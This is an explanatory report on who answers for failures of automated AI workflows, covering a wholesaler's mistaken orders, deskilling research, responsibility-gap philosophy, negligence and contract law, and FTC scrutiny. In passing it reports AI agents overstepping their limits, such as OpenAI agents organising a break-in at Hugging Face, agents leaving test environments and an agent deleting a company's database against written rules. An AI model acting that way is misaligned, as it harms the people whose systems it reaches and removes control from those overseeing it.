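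### A repair, a refund or a court finding

Current accuracy is good enough to help with repairs, because a wrong guess wastes little more than an engineer's time. The engineer can look at the suspect step, try a fix and see whether it works. A short list of suspects is often enough. On 126 short traces with natural failures, RecordRoute's top three suspects included the labelled step 78% of the time. Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions for agents working on spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents' success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than after revisions based on an existing diagnosis method.

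A refund needs more certainty, since an error moves money to the wrong company, but it may not require finding the exact step. If the same vendor supplied both the reading step and the checker, the wholesaler would complain to that vendor in either case. If they came from different vendors, the wholesaler would need to know which agent was at fault, and DeFA identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. Two companies might sensibly accept that error rate for disputes over a €40 box, where an expert's time would cost more than the sum at stake. For the wholesaler's total excess of €132,000, they should pay an expert to read the trace.

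A court should not treat an attribution method's output as a finding. A step accuracy of 52.7% is an average over 184 traces, most of them short, so it is weak evidence that the method is "more likely than not" to be right in a particular case. On the longest traces, the same method was right about one time in six. Courts also have their own tests of causation, which do not necessarily select the earliest step.

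An engineer could still use the verdict to find evidence that a court can examine. In the wholesaler's case, this would be the saved price list, the recorded pack size of 1, and a replay in which changing only that number reduces the order from 600 boxes to 50. Even that evidence may be hard to assemble in a real dispute. The researchers had free access to every trace in their collections, whereas opposing companies have reason to blame different steps and may be slow to hand over their records.

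## What is lost when no person was present, and who gets the blame?

When a person places a wrong order, an investigator can ask them what happened. An automated workflow's trace can provide some of the same information, but it contains only what somebody chose to record. A fully automated workflow also runs without people who know things nobody has written down and who sometimes stop because something looks odd. When it fails, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame.

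### What a buyer would have noticed

Suppose an experienced buyer had placed the wholesaler's order every evening before the company automated the job. Having ordered 50 boxes the night before, the buyer would have seen at once that 600 was wrong. The buyer would know roughly how many boxes fit on the shelves, and that the same number can mean a different quantity after a supplier rewrites its price list. By the second night, the buyer would have remembered that the previous order contained 7,200 items, enough for 12 days. The workflow instead ordered a 72-day supply over six nights, and nothing in it would have prevented a seventh order.

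Now that engineers know about the failure, they could write a rule for each of these points, but a buyer doesn't have to think of the rules in advance. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. A buyer interrupting the routine to phone the supplier is an example of this variation.

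That phone call stops the process where nobody had planned a stop. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a computer scientist's essay about agents that use tools, calls such a pause "the human interval between knowing and doing", in which people hesitate and ask whether to act at all. The supplier may have lost this pause too. A sales clerk who received an order 12 times the usual size might have called to check it, but an automated order desk would probably accept it.

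According to Stuff (2026), people tend to step in once a price looks wrong or a customer complains. By then, they can correct the outcome but can no longer supervise the decision.

A human buyer can also explain an order afterwards. If the buyer had ordered 600 boxes, the manager could ask whether it was a slip, a misreading of the list or a bet that prices would rise. The buyer might lie or misremember, but the manager could press for details and compare them with what colleagues recall. The automated reading step left only a number, and an agent's later account of its reasons is unreliable.

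Finally, the company loses people who could do the work if the software stopped. Stanford Law School warns that when code nobody has read fails in a software factory, nobody may know why or how to repair it, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier. HumanLayer's painstaking debugging after about four months suggests that the difficulty can arise much sooner. But its engineers did find the fault, so they had not lost the knowledge completely.

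Buyers misread units too, and a tired buyer with 200 items to order might well approve a wrong quantity. A good workflow may make fewer mistakes than the buyer did, but its mistakes are more likely to repeat because there is no buyer who might notice the boxes arriving on Wednesday and question Monday's order.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined chemical plants and similar systems in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the rest. These include the hardest cases, and the operator no longer gets the everyday practice that would help with them.

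Bainbridge argues that skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been watching a process may perform like a beginner, overshooting and correcting repeatedly where an experienced operator would need only a few smooth adjustments to bring the process to a new level. The operator has to take over just when the plant is malfunctioning and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results.

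Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get this feel. Someone who suddenly has to take over must act without it.

Watching the controls is a poor substitute for using them. Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously", whereas the wholesaler's workflow failed without obvious signs.

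The wholesaler's buyer would get very little practice. A nightly workflow that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails about twice a year, so a buyer who used to place an order every evening would now handle only two a year, both difficult. This is why Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Some of the argument doesn't apply well to office work. A nuclear reactor can fail within seconds, while the wholesaler has all day between orders. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and stopping the wholesaler's workflow would at worst leave some shelves empty. The buyer needs to know what a normal order looks like, but doesn't need to react quickly.

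That knowledge may last only one generation. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The wholesaler's present staff can see that 600 boxes is absurd, but a new employee who has only ever read the workflow's summaries might not.

### Evidence from people who work with AI

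*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. The paper is a review with no new experiment, and its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and long reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so its user relies on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is right because it passes its tests.

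Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce models whose plans are easier to skim and harder to judge. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795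 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the drop.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. In a quiz right after the task, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone needs most when diagnosing a failed workflow.

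Better AI can make people less careful. In a 2022 field experiment described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Compared with recruiters given worse AI, those given better AI judged the applications less accurately, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

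Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. This evidence is much weaker, because a change in brain activity during one task doesn't show that anyone has become worse at supervising.

None of these experiments involved people supervising agents, but together they make Bainbridge's argument more credible for AI. The Polish study is the closest match, since it measured how well experts performed without the automation. Those doctors were still examining patients themselves. A buyer whose company has fully automated ordering gets no practice and would probably lose at least as much skill, though nobody has measured this directly.

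However, experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that people can learn to supervise an agent while watching it. Critics of Mitchell and colleagues' position also expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. This reply is convincing for complicated programming tasks, but less so for the wholesaler's order, where anyone could read the €24,000 total.

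*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines what supervision requires in practice, drawing on fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists run set tasks and examine the outputs and traces afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. Closer review sometimes reveals that a seemingly good result came from a shortcut or misaligned data.

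Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, which fits Dell'Acqua's result. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not fully independent.)

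Companies can do something about skill loss. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. If the wholesaler's buyer placed the order by hand one night a week, they would practise on about 52 ordinary orders a year.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. But Bainbridge thought artificially increasing a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A sensible compromise would be to tell staff that such tests happen and run them on a copy of the workflow that cannot place real orders.

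### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody may have the control and foresight that blame normally requires. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, so the maker answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias therefore thought it would be unfair to blame either for the harm. In his view, society had to stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

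Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models do not change from one night's order to the next, but their behaviour is still hard to predict, especially with new documents. Nobody at the wholesaler chose to buy 600 boxes. The vendor did not know that the supplier would change its list, and the model developer had probably never heard of either company.

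Other writers argue that each person bears too little responsibility, rather than that no one bears any. Giessler (2026) summarises the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument about "responsibility evaporation", in which the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that a paper in the journal Digital Society uses the term "responsibility cascade" for how moral responsibility diminishes across the steps of a workflow.

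A person who connects five programs and lets them spend money without a limit is no less responsible than if they had used one program for the whole task. Responsibility is more likely to be diluted when several companies supply the parts and nobody is in charge of the whole.

### Can the gap be filled?

Blame seldom requires that people could foresee the particular behaviour that caused harm, although Matthias's argument assumes that it does. A driver who knows that a car's brakes are worn is to blame for driving it, even if he cannot predict at which corner it will crash. Likewise, anyone familiar with language models could have known that one would misread a document sooner or later, and that a limit of €5,000 would contain the loss, even though nobody could have known that the reading step would misread this price list on this night.

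Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar point about an agent that deletes a company's live systems. A person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They argue that calling the agent "autonomous" hides these decisions because the word has two meanings. Engineers mean only that the agent runs without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers mean the capacity to act on principles one has considered and accepted.

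The philosopher Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it matters. Both questions are worth asking about workflows in which people set only the goals. If the wholesaler had set a spending limit, checked orders against the supplier's list and installed an alarm, and a new kind of failure had got past all three, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. It isn't obvious that this would be worse than any other accident, at least when the harm is financial and someone can pay for it.

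Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking people for reasons and demanding that they change, as well as blaming them. This reply only partly works when people set only the goals. The wholesaler's manager can explain why the company let software place orders without a limit, but nobody can give a reason for the misreading the way a buyer could for a choice. After a serious injury, the victim may reasonably want both explanations.

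*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems covered by the term "responsibility gap". In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the outcome to the people it affects, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain it to citizens. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when people do not know or do not accept that preventing it is their job.

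Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. A company can meet the second condition by training and appointing someone, even if that person never sees an individual order. The wholesaler's workflow failed the first condition. Any buyer would have treated the 12 days' stock on the way as a reason not to order, but nobody had built that reason into the system.

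Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no culpability gap but that gaps in accountability and active responsibility remain. This position is the most persuasive one for most of the failures described so far, though "no culpability gap" is too strong for a careful company that meets a truly new failure. In the case of Anthropic's false murder tip, it was fairly easy to find a human decision to criticise, but no one had had the job of asking where the model might send its invented answers.

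### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that blame falls on someone who deserves little of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

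In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the task of watching a car that usually drove itself. Bainbridge considered it humanly impossible to keep up that kind of monitoring for long. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency.

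A fully automated workflow has no equivalent of a safety driver to blame, so the blame must fall on someone or something else. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that harms involving AI usually have many interconnected causes, from which society and the courts single out a few. An employee who talks to the customer, or whose name is on an approval form, is easy to single out.

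*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 people in the United States who had used an AI or rule-based system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. In healthcare, the system advised doctors, who made the final decision and answered for it. In finance, the system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result. In management, the system's schedules or recommendations became the default, and one participant said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

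Lee and colleagues call the bank workers "explainers-of-record". One said that refused customers ask the worker for an explanation because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". Another had seen two very similar applicants get different answers and could only apologise. Two described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical event or a natural disaster. The workers thought the system had missed something important, but they had few ways to add this information or change the result.

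The paper's term for the general problem is "accountability-authority asymmetry": a worker still answers for an outcome after the power to decide it has moved partly or fully to the AI. The evidence is detailed and can show that the problem exists, but there were too few interviews to show how common it is. Each role also came from a different field, so some of the differences between roles may come from banking or medicine rather than from the AI. Most of the systems produced single decisions or schedules, not long runs of actions by agents.

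A larger research project found much the same, according to SmarterArticles. Writing in Harvard Business Review in July 2026, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić drew on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology and reported that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. Where workers could no longer learn from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

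### Should every agent have a named owner?

Business writers now often advise companies to put one person in charge of each agent. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner accountable for the agent's behaviour as well as its benefits. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group gave similar advice in September 2026, after asking a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed that it will, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

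The vote shows that most of these experts do not think an agent can take responsibility, but not that naming an employee solves the problem. The panel's organisers recommended both "Name a human accountable for every decision" and "Govern the system, not the agent", with responsibility shared between developers, deployers and the people who decide what the agent is for. SmarterArticles objects that a company can name someone far more easily than it can organise shared responsibility, so it may do only the first and leave the named employee as the crumple zone.

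There is still a good case for naming an owner. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, separate teams at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. An owner who received all their reports would have had a much better chance of connecting them. Naming an owner before launch also gives someone a personal reason to ask what the workflow may spend and who will read its alarms. Without an owner, each department can assume that another has asked.

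One precedent comes from science, where Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent cannot be an author because it cannot be morally responsible. The scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the work. These duties are fair to scientists who choose to use an agent, take credit for the result and can hold back a paper until they are satisfied. They would be less fair to a purchasing manager who inherited an ordering workflow from the IT department and could not change it.

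Whether a named owner is useful or just a convenient person to blame depends mainly on the powers that come with the role. Passi and Singh advise companies to assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to carry it out. For the wholesaler, that might mean the following.

| The owner answers for | The owner needs |
|---|---|
| How much the workflow can lose in a night | Power to set a spending limit and to refuse a launch without one |
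| How soon someone notices a wrong order | Paid time to read results, or staff on call |
| Explaining an order to the company or a supplier | Access to the full trace, including the vendor's part |
| Preventing a repeat | A budget for repairs and the right to switch the workflow off |

The owner should not answer for things that only other companies control, such as how the developer trained the model or whether the vendor changed it without notice.

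The company should also record who made the important decisions before launch, because a form naming the owner doesn't show this. Suppose the purchasing manager was the named owner and had asked for a €5,000 limit, but the finance director had refused to pay for it. Blaming the manager for the €132,000 would be unjust and would draw attention away from the finance director's decision. If instead the vendor had offered the limit for free and the manager had turned it down to avoid dealing with blocked orders, the manager would deserve much of the blame.

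## Who is liable under existing law and contracts?

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot own money or be sued. Anyone seeking compensation for a workflow's mistake has to claim against the deployer, the vendor or the model developer. The employee named as the workflow's owner may lose their job over the failure, but a claimant will usually prefer to sue a company that can pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which was contrary to the airline's policy. When the passenger sought the money, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted in *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill by California's Assembly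 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tribunal held that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded the passenger about C$812, and Air Canada said it would comply.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. The case was also easy because the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the company that ran the chatbot had also sold the ticket.

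Deciding which company acted through the software can be harder. Perplexity makes an AI shopping assistant that logs in to users' Amazon accounts and buys things at their direction. Amazon sued under federal and California hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". They concluded that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

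The judges limited the ruling to the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways. If courts extended the reasoning, it would favour vendors over deployers, because courts would treat a wholesaler that used a vendor's ordering agent, not the vendor, as having acted.

### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with any of the companies will usually have to sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a later analysis of the same bill, lists what a claimant in California must prove. The table applies these requirements to a shop that lost sales because the wholesaler's surplus boxes blocked its delivery.

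| The shop must prove | In this case | How the lack of people affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: the wholesaler had to take care to avoid this harm | Doubtful, because the shop lost only money | Little effect |
| Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would | It set no spending limit | The careless decision may be months old |
| Causation: the carelessness led to the harm | A limit would have blocked the order | Proof depends on the trace |
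| Foreseeability: harm of this kind was predictable | Models are known to misread documents | The company can call this error unpredictable |
| Damage: the shop suffered a loss | Lost sales | Little effect |

The shop's first difficulty is the economic loss rule, which applies whether or not AI is involved. Under this rule, American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which leaves most business losses to contract law. Someone injured by a falling box would not face this obstacle.

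When a person makes a mistake, the claimant can point to what that person did at the time as evidence of a breach. In a fully automated workflow, the carelessness is in earlier decisions about design, testing and permissions, and the evidence is in the company's files. In a hypothetical example from the Californian analysis, a company skips safety tests to save money and releases navigation software that makes a car accelerate at a road closure. An injured pedestrian would have a strong case, but only once they learned about the skipped tests. American courts can order a company to hand over such documents after a suit has begun, but the cost would be out of proportion to a small loss.

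Judges often decide what care was reasonable by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a vendor could build in a spending limit for €1,000 per customer, and a customer without one had a 5% chance of losing €132,000. The expected loss is €6,600, so leaving out the limit would be careless. The difficulty in practice is P. Companies seldom publish their workflows' failures, so a claimant has little evidence of how likely one was.

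The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that what counts as reasonable care now may look negligent once industry standards become more settled, according to a summary of its analysis in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

A model's unpredictability helps a defendant most in arguing that the harm was not foreseeable. As with moral blame, the test is usually whether the kind of harm was predictable, so a vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could expect a misread price list. OpenAI could argue more plausibly that nobody expected hundreds of its agents to organise an attack through a file service, although its staff had seen some of the warning signs.

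Under the American doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from an unexplained accident if such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The doctrine suits a barrel falling from a warehouse window better than an automated workflow, because even a carefully designed workflow will sometimes make a mistake, and several companies may each control part of it.

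Under California's rule of comparative negligence, a court reduces a successful claimant's award by the share of fault that belongs to the claimant or to third parties. If a court valued the wholesaler's loss at €132,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the wholesaler for setting no limit, the vendor would owe €79,200. The vendor would also argue that the wholesaler should have noticed the first night's order and avoided the other five.

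### An employer's liability for its agents

An employer is liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. When a company's human buyer carelessly harms someone, the victim therefore only has to prove the buyer's carelessness to claim against the company.

Vicarious liability fits software badly because the company's liability depends on the employee's. An AI agent has no legal duty of care to breach, so the company is not vicariously liable for what it does. A company that uses an automated workflow instead of an employee to do its purchasing may therefore remove the victim's easiest way to get compensation. The victim would then have to prove that someone was careless in setting up the workflow.

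Courts could treat AI agents like employees, but this might help defendants. Employers are usually not liable when an employee abandons the job to do something entirely unrelated. A company whose agent broke into a stranger's computers could argue that the break-in was just as unrelated to the agent's task. It would be odd if a company became less responsible the further its software departed from its task.

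Lawyers also use "agent" differently from engineers. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what the software did.

A vendor can also be an agent of its customers. According to PYMNTS, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Under that theory, Workday itself would be liable because the employers had in effect handed it part of their hiring. The theory could apply to other vendors whose software makes decisions for customers, but it comes from employment law, where the statutes mention agents explicitly,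 so it may be less useful to a wholesaler.

### Defective products

American product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Some of these claims fall under strict liability, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. For a design defect, many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

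The lack of people matters less here because the claim concerns the product, not anyone's conduct at the time. The wholesaler's workflow had an obvious alternative design, in which the checker consulted the supplier's price list. A claimant could show this without proving who chose the original design or why.

Another obstacle is that American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but other courts may disagree. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the harm and already existed when the product left the vendor, which is difficult if the deployer has since changed the instructions or the developer has updated the model. A single wrong answer does not prove a defect, because every model makes some errors.

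The economic loss rule usually also blocks these claims when a product causes only financial loss. The wholesaler could therefore have no product claim against its vendor even if the workflow was badly designed.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June on ten counts, including negligence and strict product liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The attorney general's suit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, so a ruling might clarify whether such software is a product without settling much about automated workflows.

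### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

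The section therefore does not automatically make anyone liable. If the shop sued in California, the wholesaler could not argue that its ordering agent had acted on its own. It could instead argue that the vendor had designed a useless checker, that the supplier had changed its list without warning, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. The shop would still have to prove everything in the table above.

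The defence was largely hypothetical when legislators banned it. The California Legislature's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" and says nobody had tested the defence in court. Baker Botts, a law firm, says some AI developers had tried it, but its example is Air Canada, an airline rather than an AI developer, which lost its case.

TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the bill could create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. The Senate later added a clause clarifying that other defences remained available, which answers much of TechNet's objection.

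However, the clause is hard for judges to apply, because a defendant who says "we could not have foreseen what the model would do" is making much the same argument as one who says "the model acted autonomously". According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill was meant to rule out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Judges could reasonably separate the two arguments by letting defendants present evidence of what they knew and tested, but not letting them use the model's autonomy as an excuse in itself.

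No court appears to have ruled on the section yet. For now, it probably mainly affects how companies prepare. Baker Botts points out that the remaining defences depend on records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, which many organisations do not keep. The firm also advises companies to review their contracts, because a deployer cannot blame the AI even if the deployer barely understood the vendor's model.

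### How contracts move the loss

The wholesaler has two relevant contracts, one with the supplier, which wants payment for the boxes, and one with the vendor that sold the workflow.

The orders probably bind the wholesaler. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a contract even if no person was aware of the programs' actions. European legal systems generally reach a similar result by treating a program's message as a message from its user.

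A buyer can sometimes cancel a contract made by mistake if the seller knew, or should have known, about the mistake. A sales clerk might well have suspected one here, but if the supplier's order desk was also automated, nobody did. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, found nothing that would justify cancelling the trades, and held that the exchange had been wrong to reverse them. Under that approach, automation on both sides makes it harder for the wholesaler to cancel its orders.

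To win a contract claim against the vendor, the wholesaler has to show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract and that this caused the loss. If the vendor had promised that orders would match the supplier's pack sizes, the wholesaler would not have to prove carelessness, and the saved price list and purchase order would be strong evidence of a breach. A promise to provide the service with reasonable care would be much less useful, because it raises the same questions as a negligence claim.

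Vendors can use contracts to limit what they owe. Under "as is" terms, a vendor promises nothing about how well its software will work. A liability cap sets the most the vendor will pay, however large the loss, and the contract may also exclude some kinds of loss, such as lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or the claims against it. The vendor might indemnify the wholesaler against a suit by the shop, or the contract might require the wholesaler to indemnify the vendor.

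Suppose the vendor broke its promise and the contract caps its liability at €30,000 a year. The wholesaler would recover €30,000 of its €132,000 in excess spending and bear the other €102,000. The excess passed €30,000 on the second night, and wrong orders after that would cost the vendor nothing more under the contract. The cap therefore also weakens the vendor's financial reason to detect a failure quickly.

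The wording of the cap could greatly change how much the vendor owes. If the cap applied per incident instead of per year, the wholesaler would argue that there had been six incidents costing €22,000 each, all below the cap, and that the vendor owed the full €132,000. The vendor would reply that one misreading of one price list had caused all the orders, making them a single incident with a limit of €30,000. A trace could help settle this by showing whether the workflow read the list again each night or reused the first night's record.

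The wholesaler's loss may also be smaller than its excess spending, because it still has the boxes. If it sold all 3,300 at half price, it would recover €66,000 and lose €66,000, before storage costs. With an annual cap, the vendor would still pay €30,000, and the wholesaler would bear the other €36,000.

The wholesaler has no contract with the model developer. The vendor does, but that contract may have its own liability cap, so the vendor may be unable to recover from the developer what it pays the wholesaler. A customer's contracts with other companies can also leave it with the loss. JPMorgan's terms, for example, reportedly make customers bear losses that their own AI agents cause.

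A contract binds only its parties, so the cap would not apply to the shop. Many legal systems also refuse to enforce a cap when the company acted deliberately, and some refuse when it was grossly negligent. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the agent in practice.

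A business with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap, or one that does not apply to orders above an agreed size. A small wholesaler would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Setting its own limit of €5,000 per order is likely to be worth more to it than any claim against the vendor.

### The FTC on "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has firmly and publicly opposed blaming agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what it is told, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies claimed to have lost control of an AI system, audit trails later showed that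 it had followed instructions.

Ferguson's argument fits the wholesaler's workflow well, since the ordering agent followed its instructions using a wrong number. It fits other failures less well. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Brinsa points out that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke the company's written rules, although it used only access that the company's systems had made available. The argument is stronger if it holds people responsible for the access they give an agent, whether or not the agent follows their instructions.

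Ferguson's position is not law, and he has not always favoured holding AI companies liable for what their products do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued in his dissent that a company selling a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. That standard would still allow a case against a developer that runs its own agents, because the developer is both seller and user.

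The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The investigation reportedly covers the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives. The FTC has not announced a finding against any of the three organizations.

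Zweifel-Keegan expects detailed logs of agents' authority and limits to become a de facto standard because Ferguson relies on audit trails. The wholesaler would need much the same records to make a claim against its vendor.

### Suits and investigations over OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim over the July break-in but has not sued. The table lists the suits that others have filed, along with Florida's earlier suit.

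| Who is suing | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices | Penalties, damages, court orders |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | September | OpenAI | Hacking and unfair competition laws | Court orders |
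| Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair competition law | Court orders |
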